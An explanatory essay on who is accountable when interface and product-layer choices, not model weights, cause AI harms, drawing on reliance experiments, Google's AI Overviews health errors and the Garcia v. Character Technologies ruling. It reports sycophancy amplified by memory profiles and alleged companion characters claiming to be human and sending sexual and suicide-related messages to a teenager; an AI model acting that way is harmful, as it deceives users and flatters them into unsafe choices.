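# Who is accountable when interface choices rather than model weights cause harm

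## The parts of an AI product and who controls them

An AI product such as a chatbot or an automated search summary consists of a model and the ordinary software around it. At the core of the model are its weights, numbers set during training that determine how it responds to a given input. The product layer is everything around the weights that a company can change without retraining: the system prompt (standing instructions that reach the model before the user's message), memory of earlier conversations, search, connected tools, and filters that block or cut text. The interface is the part of the product layer that the user sees and operates, including layout, warnings, voice, typing indicators, notifications and default settings.

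Two products can run on identical weights and differ a great deal in how much harm they do. Separate companies often control the separate parts, too, which makes it hard to say who should answer when someone gets hurt. Four parties matter. The model developer trains the model and supplies it. The application builder turns the model into a product by designing the product layer. The deployer puts the finished application to use, for instance with its customers, patients or staff, and the user reads the output and acts on it. (The EU AI Act has its own legal definitions of "provider" and "deployer", which do not line up exactly with these roles.)

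One company often fills several of the roles. Google trains the Gemini models, builds AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results), and offers them to the public. OpenAI trains the GPT models and builds ChatGPT, but a hospital that buys ChatGPT for its staff is the deployer. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), researchers at MIT and Penn State built a chatbot website around OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini and gave it to college students for two weeks. They chose to send each participant's whole conversation history with every query, and they capped the length of the answers. The researchers were both application builder and deployer, and OpenAI made none of those choices.

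### Testing whether the interface caused the harm

As a working test, the interface was a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened with the same model weights and a different interface.

A hidden warning is a clear example. Google has said that AI Overviews inform people when it is important to seek expert advice. A Guardian investigation, carried in the Irish Examiner as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, found no such warning when medical advice first appeared. Users saw it only after clicking "Show more", below all the extra advice and in a smaller, lighter font. Suppose someone acts on a wrong summary without seeing the warning and is harmed. Google could have put the warning at the top without changing the model's weights. If the reader would have heeded it there, the harm meets the test for harm caused by an interface choice.

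*A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety* (Subramanian, 2026) describes banner blindness, the habit of overlooking information that stays visible on a screen. Even a prominent warning prevents no harm if nobody reads it, so testing whether a different interface would have prevented the harm requires evidence of how people behave with both versions. Experiments on reliance can supply some of that evidence.

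Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, can come from both training and the product layer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) narrows it to inappropriate agreement, in which the model goes along with what users believe, want or think of themselves when it should push back. In human ratings of the kind developers train on, the more agreeable answer had only a slight advantage, which was often largest where agreement was warranted. Training a small model against automated grading rubrics that stressed values such as empathy raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points, compared with rubrics that played those values down. Personalisation had the largest effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile matched to the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points.

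The weights are the same with and without the memory profile, so the extra flattery meets the test for harm caused by an interface choice. Memory works out of sight, but turning it on by default is an interface choice. The weights also matter. Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles were associated with increases in overly agreeable advice of 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini, but with no significant change for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. An application builder could therefore add the same memory feature to two models and cause harm with only one of them.

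A person who sues may also have trouble proving that the memory feature caused their harm. Suppose a model wrongly agrees with 20 percent of messages that call for correction (an invented baseline), and a memory profile raises this to about 27 percent. The feature then accounts for 7 of every 27 bad answers, or about a quarter. Civil courts generally require proof that a cause was more likely than not. On those numbers alone, the injured user would lose, even though the feature plainly hurts people in the aggregate.

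Some harms come from the content of an answer rather than its presentation. *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (Health Tech World, 2026) describes an AI Overview that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty food. Specialists said this was the opposite of standard advice and that following it could increase patients' risk of death. Changing the font or the voice would not have corrected the advice. Google disputed the Guardian's examples. According to Search Engine Journal, it told the newspaper that many were "incomplete screenshots" and that the vast majority of Overviews are factual and helpful.

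Failing the test does not clear the application builder of responsibility, because a builder who cannot make an answer true can still choose not to show it. Google removed the summaries for two searches about normal ranges in liver tests after the Guardian's reporting, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*. This product-layer fix required no retraining.

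### Is safety a property of the model?

The best-known argument for looking beyond the weights is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology. Their leading example is a phishing email, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. Nothing in the text is malicious, because the harmful content is on the linked web page, which the model never receives. To make the model refuse all phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly downstream, in tools such as email scanners, and that a safety question has no clear meaning without a specified context of use.

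The essay is about misuse, a limit that people who quote its title often leave out. It sets aside overreliance on flawed models for medical or legal advice, and accepts that studying models makes sense for those harms. It also allows exceptions within misuse, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is wrong whatever anyone does with it. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some interventions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements either way do not help. O'Keefe seems to be right about harms from AI advice, since the pancreatic cancer error has to be fixed in the answer and the buried disclaimer in the design of the page.

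Safety engineers have terms for the same divide. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "downstream" for the safety of a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car with its roads, speed limits and weather. Interface harms fall into this category almost by definition. "Upstream" refers to the safety of frontier models, where the typical worries are a model that evades human control or explains how to make bombs.

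### A symptom app

In a hypothetical case, Company A develops a general-purpose model and licenses it to Company B, which builds a symptom-advice app on it. When someone describes symptoms, the model's output usually includes caveats that it cannot examine anyone and that certain signs mean a person should see a doctor promptly. Company B considers these caveats clutter, so its software removes them and puts a green tick beside the remaining text. Clinic C offers the app to its patients. One patient describes a symptom, reads a short, reassuring answer with a tick next to it, and delays care while the illness gets worse.

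If restoring the caveats and removing the tick, without changing Company A's weights, would have led the patient to go to the doctor in time, this is an interface harm.

In a similar case in 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had built its product on a Volvo, and its software disabled the supplier's driver-assistance features whenever the software was driving. According to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), Volvo's system would probably have braked and stopped the car in time.

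### Four legal routes

The patient, or a public authority, could go after the companies in several ways.

To prove negligence, an injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person or company, and caused the harm as a result. American judges sometimes express the standard as an inequality from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If keeping the caveats would cost Company B $20,000 a year in lost subscriptions, and deleting them creates a one-in-ten chance each year of a $1 million injury, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. That is more than the $20,000 burden, so the deletion is careless under this test.

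In many legal systems, product liability makes a manufacturer answerable for harm from a defective product even if it took care. American lawyers distinguish manufacturing defects, where one copy comes out wrong, from missing or inadequate warnings and from design defects, where a flaw in the design makes every copy unreasonably dangerous. To decide whether a design is defective, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury, while others ask what an ordinary consumer would expect. The alternative-design question is close to the fixed-weights test, with the restored caveats as the alternative. Company A might face a claim as a component manufacturer, meaning a company that makes a part of someone else's product. Under the usual American rule, it would be liable if the part itself was defective, or if it took a substantial part in integrating the component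 into a design that turned out defective. All of this assumes that software counts as a "product", which courts have disagreed about.

Consumer protection law forbids misleading and unfair commercial practices. The green tick could count as misleading if people take it to mean that a clinician has checked the answer. A regulator can often act on that before anyone falls ill.

Regulatory duties come from statutes that set out in advance what companies must do. Washington State's HB 2225, for example, sets how often a companion chatbot must disclose that it is not human. A company can breach such a duty without injuring anyone. In some places, an injured person can also use the breach as evidence of negligence.

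### Four principles for placing responsibility

The legal rules rest on some simpler ideas about who should be responsible. The most natural is control, the idea that whoever made a choice is responsible for it. Company B decided to strip the caveats, so by this principle it is responsible.

The strongest objection is that control over a complex system is usually spread out, and people tend to blame whoever was visibly nearest to the harm. Elish, an anthropologist, named this pattern the moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

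In two of Elish's cases, interface design contributed to an accident. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout, and they shut off pumps that should have kept running. Newspapers blamed human error. On Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the automation handed control to the pilots. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which came back on each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American coverage focused on the pilots.

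Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s that delivered massive overdoses while its display showed that no dose had been given. The technicians escaped blame, partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish writes about public blame and leaves legal liability aside, but the warning applies to the symptom app, where the nearest human is the patient who waited, or perhaps a nurse at Clinic C who recommended the app.

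Another principle places responsibility on whoever could have prevented the harm with the least expense or effort, a party economists and lawyers call the least cost avoider. Company B seems the obvious candidate, since it had only to leave the caveats alone. But the party that could most easily have prevented the harm isn't always the one at fault. If Company A could have ruled out medical apps with one clause in its licence, this principle might point to Company A, although Company B deleted the caveats. It can even point to the patient, who could easily have phoned the clinic. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the patient had no way to tell which answers needed checking, and an app is useless if every answer requires a phone call.

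A company that knew of a danger and went ahead is also more accountable than one that did not know. But this gives companies a reason not to look for dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this incentive in red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses. If a developer discovers a misuse it cannot prevent and releases the model anyway, it must admit that it knew, so it is better off not discovering the misuse. Company B has the same reason never to measure how many users put off seeing a doctor. Courts deal with this, imperfectly, by asking what a company should have known.

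Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that developers morally ought to bear some of the social costs of harmful uses because they profit from beneficial ones, and they add that the law has no tool to enforce this. But profit is weak evidence of fault. Company A may earn a fraction of a cent per answer and Company B may be losing money, while a free app from a charity could hurt the same patient in the same way. Profit seems a better guide to who should pay into a compensation fund than to who did wrong.

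On the facts given, control, cost and knowledge mostly favour holding Company B responsible, partly because the example is so simple. The answer would shift if Clinic C had received many complaints about the app.

### The user, and what 272 experts thought

There is a serious case for holding users responsible too, because they know things about their own situation that no company upstream can know, and they make the final decision. In a survey of AI experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), one participant compared AI to a knife, arguing that if the law holds the manufacturer more responsible than the criminal, manufacturers will end up selling blunt knives and criminals will switch to clubs. Another objected to treating users as innocent victims, saying that most toxic content comes from people prodding the system for it.

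Both comments fit users who set out to do something bad, and the participants were writing about discrimination and toxic content. The patient using the symptom app is the person harmed, and could not see that anyone had removed the caveats. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) makes a related point about professionals who use AI support. They may stay responsible for the final decision while the system shifts what they pay attention to and what they feel confident about. Holding users responsible is most convincing where the interface gave them a fair chance to judge.

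The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and may revise their answers over several rounds. From September to November 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks, including "overreliance and unsafe use", which covers treating AI systems as human, trusting them too much and depending on them. For each risk in their own area, they scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Across nearly all the risks, developers of general-purpose models and governments, regulators and standards bodies received median scores of 4 to 5. The experts rated users and people whom AI affects indirectly as moderately responsible at most, although they judged these two groups the most vulnerable.

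That pattern holds across risks in general, and it is weaker evidence about overreliance than it may appear. One expert who commented specifically on overreliance gave developers primary responsibility "in some sense", but argued that firms that buy or license a model can ignore even effective safeguards, have incentives to do so, and are responsible if they do. This describes Company B fairly well. But the study has no separate category for application builders. It defines a "deployer" as anyone who implements AI in a product or service, inside an organisation or for customers, so Company B and Clinic C are both deployers, and Company B might also count as a specialised developer. Participants also gave a single score to cover who has the duty to act, who has the skills and resources, and whose conduct contributes to the harm. Saeri and colleagues regard the remaining disagreement about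 responsibility as largely a dispute over values (how to weigh near causes against distant ones, and where in the supply chain liability should fall), and they do not expect more data to settle it.

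## Experiments on how interfaces change reliance

### Medical advice in a chat window

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot helps ordinary people decide what to do about a medical problem. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them scenarios to act out, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose a health service, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted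 website.

Given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and picked the right service in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and picked the right service in fewer than 44.2 percent. Compared with these users, the control group picked the right service about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

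Some of the loss came from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the team read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66 to 73 percent of the time, well below their rate without users. Users also dropped many of the good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were right. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7 percent were right, so users could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones.

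All three chatbot groups used the same chat window, so the trial didn't test whether a different interface on the same weights would have done better, though it might have. Two GPT-4o users described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A form that asked about onset before the model answered could have fixed that, and so could training the model to ask. Much of the failure was also underreliance, since users ignored correct advice.

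The trial is stronger evidence about testing. Bean and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4o playing the patients, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time. Their scores on each scenario were unrelated to how hard real people found it. A company that has tested its model only on its own or with simulated users doesn't know how its product performs with the public.

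Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. Current models are far more capable, so the percentages do not describe today's products. The team expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but left open whether the people using them would do better.

### Voices, names and emoji

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

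The researchers detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. An earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025), reported early advantages for voice over text that faded with heavy use. People still quote that version, but the revised abstract no longer reports those advantages. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had, but this is only a correlation. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of use helped or harmed anyone overall.

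The researchers also used system prompts that changed what the chatbot said in the voice conditions, which makes the effect of sound harder to isolate. This matters less for accountability, because an application builder controls both the voice and the system prompt.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested the kind of human-like cues that plaintiffs suing the companion chatbot company Character.AI have complained about. In the main experiment, 2,400 people, 400 in each of six countries, chatted with GPT-4o about non-sensitive topics. One version of the chatbot had a human emoji, a local first name (Alex in English), an informal tone and varying response delays, while another had a robot emoji and answered promptly in neutral language. The experiment separately varied whether the chatbot was warm and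 inquisitive or factual.

The most human-like version scored 0.39 points higher than the least human-like on a five-point scale of human-likeness. It raised engagement by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the pooled sample, it did not raise trust, measured by a game played for real money in which players decide how much to hand over in the hope of a return. Participants also did not rate it as more intelligent or competent. Effects on trust and engagement differed by country, and a design that raised trust in one country could lower it in another.

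This is decent evidence against the assumption that a name and an emoji make everyone trust a chatbot more, but it is weak evidence about companion products. The chats in the first of the two experiments lasted about four minutes, while a companion product's user may have talked to the same character every night for months. All four researchers did the work at Google Research, and Google has a commercial interest in the answer.

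### How to calculate overreliance

Trust, engagement and loneliness are all some distance from the event that injures people, which is usually that someone acts on a wrong answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as something people do, as distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. The simplest measure is the share of wrong AI answers that users accept:

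overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

Suppose an app answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. With a plain display, users accept 72 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so overreliance is 50 percent. The company then adds a prominent warning, and users accept only 6 of the wrong answers, which lowers overreliance to 30 percent. But the same warning appears on every answer, so users also doubt the right ones and accept only 60 of them.

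Because these are yes-or-no questions, a user who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. Users reach the right decision 82 times (72 plus 10) with the plain display and 74 times (60 plus 14) with the warning. The warning reduces overreliance by 20 points, but users make more mistakes. If users accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates with a worse model, the warning would improve decisions only when the model was wrong more than about 43 percent of the time.

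But counting decisions treats all mistakes as equal, and in medicine some do more harm than others. The warning led people to accept 4 fewer wrong answers but also to reject 12 more right ones. It does more good than harm if following a wrong answer is more than three times as harmful as ignoring a right one, which seems likely if the first means an untreated illness and the second an unnecessary phone call.

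Researchers disagree about when reliance counts as excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists several criteria in use. By one, reliance is excessive if users accept the AI's suggestions more often than the AI is right. By another, it is excessive only if they accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. The users of the plain display accept 82 answers from an app that is right 80 times, so they overrely by the first criterion but fall far short of overreliance by the second, and an expert witness could use either.

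There is a further problem with counting acceptances, because a user who already believed the wrong answer would have given it without any AI. Some experiments therefore ask for an answer before showing the AI's, and count how often people switch. For numerical questions, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first answer toward the AI's, so someone who guesses 10, sees the AI's 20 and settles on 15 scores 0.5. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that such measures suit a single recommendation much better than a conversation with a chatbot. A conversation may run for many turns, mix true and false claims, and shape how a person frames the problem before they have a first answer to record. Advice about a relationship or a career may also have no right answer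 to score against. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking whether people check sources, how reliance develops over a conversation, and whether people achieved what they set out to do, sometimes weeks later.

### Confidence displays, citations and explanations

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) comes close to testing the effect of the interface alone. The study gave 192 people in the United States eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. Everyone read the same answers, and only the display of the model's uncertainty varied. One group saw no uncertainty display, one saw a single bar for the whole answer, one saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and one saw individual words shaded a darker red the less certain the model was of them. Participants could check the answers through links or a search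 panel.

| Display | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 51.7% | 17.3% |
| One bar for the whole answer | 55.1% | 23.4% |
| Score for each reasoning step | 51.9% | 18.0% |
| Shading on individual words | 57.3% | 11.4% |

People who saw the shaded words, which warned of uncertainty, agreed with the AI 73.0 percent of the time overall, compared with 67.4 percent when the display showed no uncertainty. Acceptance rose by nearly the same amount for wrong and right answers (5.6 and 5.9 points), as one would expect if the shading made people more likely to agree without making them more discerning. Neither people's ability to tell right answers from wrong nor the accuracy of their final decisions differed significantly between displays.

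The step-by-step diagram did not change agreement, but it reduced checking. On a typical question, 31.8 percent of the people who saw it clicked a link, compared with 55.7 percent of those who saw no uncertainty. People who saw the diagram also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that they may have felt able to judge the answer from the diagram alone. This is risky when the scores are unreliable, and models are often overconfident about wrong answers. An application builder can choose how to show a confidence score, but the score's reliability depends largely on the model, so a bad confidence display may be partly the model developer's doing.

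Users seem to want such displays anyway. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants agreed that it would help to know how confident a chatbot was. They could tolerate low confidence in a correct answer, but they considered high confidence in a wrong answer a serious failure that would put them off using the system. The green tick in the symptom app is this kind of display, except that nothing was measured to produce it.

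Citations are another cue that can be right or wrong. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 people in the United States search answers taken from Google's AI Overviews, and changed only what surrounded the text. Adding reference links raised people's stated trust in the answer, and raised it just as much when the researchers had replaced one of the links with a broken, invalid or invented one. For two of the nine questions, the researchers made no replacement because Google's original references were already hallucinated.

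In the same experiment, highlighting uncertain passages lowered trust, even when other passages were highlighted in green for high confidence. A line stating what percentage of users had found the information helpful also raised or lowered trust, although the researchers had chosen the percentage at random. Google's explanation of how the system works, which describes safeguards against hallucination, had no effect on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI.

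Li and Aral measured how far people said they trusted an answer, but did not test whether they would act on a false one. Their questions concerned public affairs. On the two health topics, universal healthcare and adult vaccines, the links made no significant difference to trust, but the highlighting lowered it on both. Coloured highlighting therefore made people more sceptical in this experiment and more agreeable in the other, though the two used different questions, colours and measures. A court that asks whether a "display of uncertainty" would have been a reasonable alternative design needs to know exactly which kind of display is being proposed.

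Figliè and colleagues gave 134 industrial decision-makers either an AI chatbot or an ordinary dashboard for reading factory data. The chatbot reduced mental workload and was faster on the easier tasks, but these advantages shrank as the tasks got harder. Neither interface was consistently more accurate. The dashboard contained no AI, so the comparison changed more than the interface. Participants did not prefer the chatbot as the sole basis for later decisions, which is some sign of caution.

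### Friction and permission requests

Slowing people down is an obvious remedy if they accept answers too quickly. The standard reference is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they see the AI's answer, for instance by having them decide first or wait. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which helps explain why a company competing for users might leave them out. Ibrahim and colleagues list milder versions, such as an extra click or a disclaimer at an important decision.

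Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a person's computer. Many ask for permission before acting, so they provide evidence on how people respond to repeated permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. That figure alone does not show overreliance, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Users reject 39 percent of the plans the same agent presents, so they evidently read some of what it shows them.

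Anthropic tested how people respond to dangerous commands by paying 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers stopped 143 of these, or 13.6 percent, so overreliance by the measure above was 86.4 percent. They stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Unless the timing of the swap was random, some of that drop could reflect differences between people with short and long sessions, but one would expect a similar drop with any repeated warning. Researchers use the term automation bias, which also appears in the EU AI Act, for the wider tendency to follow an automated recommendation against the evidence.

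Anthropic ran the study to support a product change. Its "auto mode" replaces most requests with an automated check, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also did not publish, alongside these figures, how often auto mode blocks safe commands, which matters because a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Even so, the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large for these problems to explain fully.

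Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers conducted in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or other worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because they used agents more. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but the finding counts against sorting users into careful and careless ones, since the same person can review one screen carefully and click through another.

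This is relevant to the argument that whoever clicked "approve" is responsible. A permission request gives the user formal control over every command, but if about 95 percent of people approve a dangerous command after 50 requests, the company that designed the sequence can predict quite well that a user will approve it.

### From an average to one person's injury

The calculation for the memory profile, which accounted for 7 of every 27 bad answers in that example, works for these experiments too. Let p₁ be the share of people who accept a wrong answer with the interface as sold, and p₀ the share who accept it with the alternative. If the interface never makes anyone more careful, then

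(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

is the probability that a given person who accepted the wrong answer would have rejected it with the alternative. To get above one half, which is what "more likely than not" requires, the interface has to more than double the rate of acceptance.

Few of these effects are close to that size. For the word-level shading tested by Villavicencio and colleagues, the fraction is (57.3 − 51.7) ÷ 57.3, or about 10 percent. No display could pass this test against their plain version, because people already accepted 51.7 percent of wrong answers with it, and doubling that rate would take it past 100 percent. A claimant needs to point to an alternative that is much better than ordinary practice, so an industry in which every product encourages overreliance is oddly well protected.

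The assumption that the interface pushes everyone the same way may also be false. Shading could make some people more trusting and others more wary, and these effects would partly cancel in the average. Out of 100 people who see the shaded version, about 57 accept a wrong answer, and up to 48 of those might have rejected it on a plain screen. The probability that shading caused any one of those 57 people to accept the answer could then be anything from 10 to 84 percent. The experiment can't narrow this range because nobody saw the same question both ways.

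Anthropic's figures differ because the testers and auto mode judged the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 of the 910 dangerous commands that testers approved, or 88 percent. Someone who lost data after approving a similar command could cite this to argue that auto mode would probably have prevented the loss. The company could reply that it chose obviously dangerous commands for the test and that real accidents are subtler, but it could hardly claim that it didn't know how poorly manual approval works.

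An average effect is often enough for a regulator. In a private lawsuit, these experiments are probably most useful for showing that the claimed effect is real and that a better design was available. The rest is better left to evidence about the person. Participants in Bean's trial were acting out someone else's symptoms, without the fear or urgency of a real emergency. A conversation log can show what a particular patient typed, what the model answered and whether a warning was on the screen, and a click record can show whether the patient opened the warning. The company that runs the application usually holds both records.

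## Character.AI and its model supplier Google

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The defendants moved to dismiss the case before either side had presented evidence. On 21 May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of the claims go ahead. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they support a plausible legal claim. The order's description of the companies' conduct is therefore Garcia's account, which no jury ever tested.

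In that account, Shazeer and De Freitas were Google engineers who built LaMDA, a language model trained on human dialogue. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November, founded Character Technologies, and launched Character.AI about a year later. In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing and received a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares). In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its model, and Google rehired both founders.

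The parties disputed whether Google had supplied a model at all. Character Technologies had its own model, but Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the model underneath it. She made this allegation "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they think is true but can't yet prove.

### What Garcia said was wrong with the app

Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, often romantically or sexually, and also with one presented as a licensed therapist. According to the complaint, he was addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from family and sport, and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. Sewell died in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with one of the characters.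 At trial, the defence could have used the diagnosis as evidence of another cause of the death, and Garcia could have used it as evidence of what the app was doing to him.

The complaint objected to many features at once. The court did not sort them by layer, but most of them can be placed.

| Alleged feature | Where it sits |
|---|---|
| An ellipsis that makes characters appear to type | Interface |
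| No mechanism for reporting problems | Interface |
| Characters labelled "Psychologist" or "Therapist" | Interface, using text from the character's description |
| No way to exclude indecent content | Interface for the setting, product layer for the filter behind it |
| No check of users' ages | Product layer |
| Frequent recommendation of supposed mental health professionals | Product layer |
| Stuttering and sounds such as "Uhm" | Probably weights and character descriptions together |
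| Characters who insist they are real people | Probably weights and character descriptions together |
| Sexual messages and remarks about suicide | Weights, though a filter could have blocked them |

The rows about human-like talk are uncertain. Users can create characters by typing in a name, a description and a definition, but Garcia alleged that the result depended mainly on Character Technologies' own programming and training data. Even if training caused the characters to claim to be human, the company could have added a standing instruction to admit to being software, or put a permanent label on the screen. Whether the cause was the interface or the model hardly matters for the company's own liability, since it controlled every layer, but it matters a good deal for Google, which could be held responsible for the weights far more easily than for a typing indicator.

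### How the court separated the app from its ideas

Garcia's strict liability claims, which do not require proof of carelessness, could succeed only if Character.AI was a "product". The defendants said it was a service. Florida's rule comes from a 1960s restatement of tort law that does not define "product" and gives only tangible examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair.

The Florida district court began by noting that American courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products, which favoured the defendants. Courts have rejected strict liability claims over a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing and over *Dungeons & Dragons* books. In those cases the harm came from what the work expressed, which courts distinguish from the physical object that carries it.

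The court then considered whether software is a product, a question on which judges have split. A California state court had called Facebook more like a service, while a federal court there had let product claims over social media functions proceed. The closest Florida precedent was *Brookes v. Lyft*, in which a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the design of the driver's app had distracted the driver. The trial court held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea in it.

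The court then divided Garcia's complaint along the same line. It treated sexual conversations and remarks about suicide as content, and missing age checks, missing reporting tools, programmed human mannerisms and the lack of a way to exclude indecent content as design choices. It reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", and concluded that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in the app. The ruling did not cover claims arising from ideas or expressions within the app.

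The line between design and content is harder to draw for a chatbot than for Lyft. A distracting screen distracts regardless of the words on it, but a chatbot's design affects users mostly through words. A chatbot's stutter, for example, is both a mannerism and text. Leaving out a filter is a design choice, but the resulting harm comes from content. Plaintiffs can therefore recast nearly any complaint about a bad message as a failure to filter, and defendants can do the reverse. The phrase "so far as" left that dispute unresolved.

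The reasoning on causation was also generous to Garcia. The app was rated 12 and over until August 2024, so an age check alone would have let a 14-year-old in. It would have helped only if the company had then treated him differently, for example by blocking romantic conversations. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company went further in 2025 and ended open-ended chat for users under 18. American courts usually bar a plaintiff from using a later fix to prove a defect, but they can admit it to show that the fix was feasible if the company disputes its feasibility.

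The design claim about age-based restrictions therefore looks the strongest, and the one about the typing ellipsis the weakest. Nobody could show that this boy would have lived if the app had displayed a plain loading symbol, and the experiments on human-like cues used four-minute chats, which are too short to settle that question.

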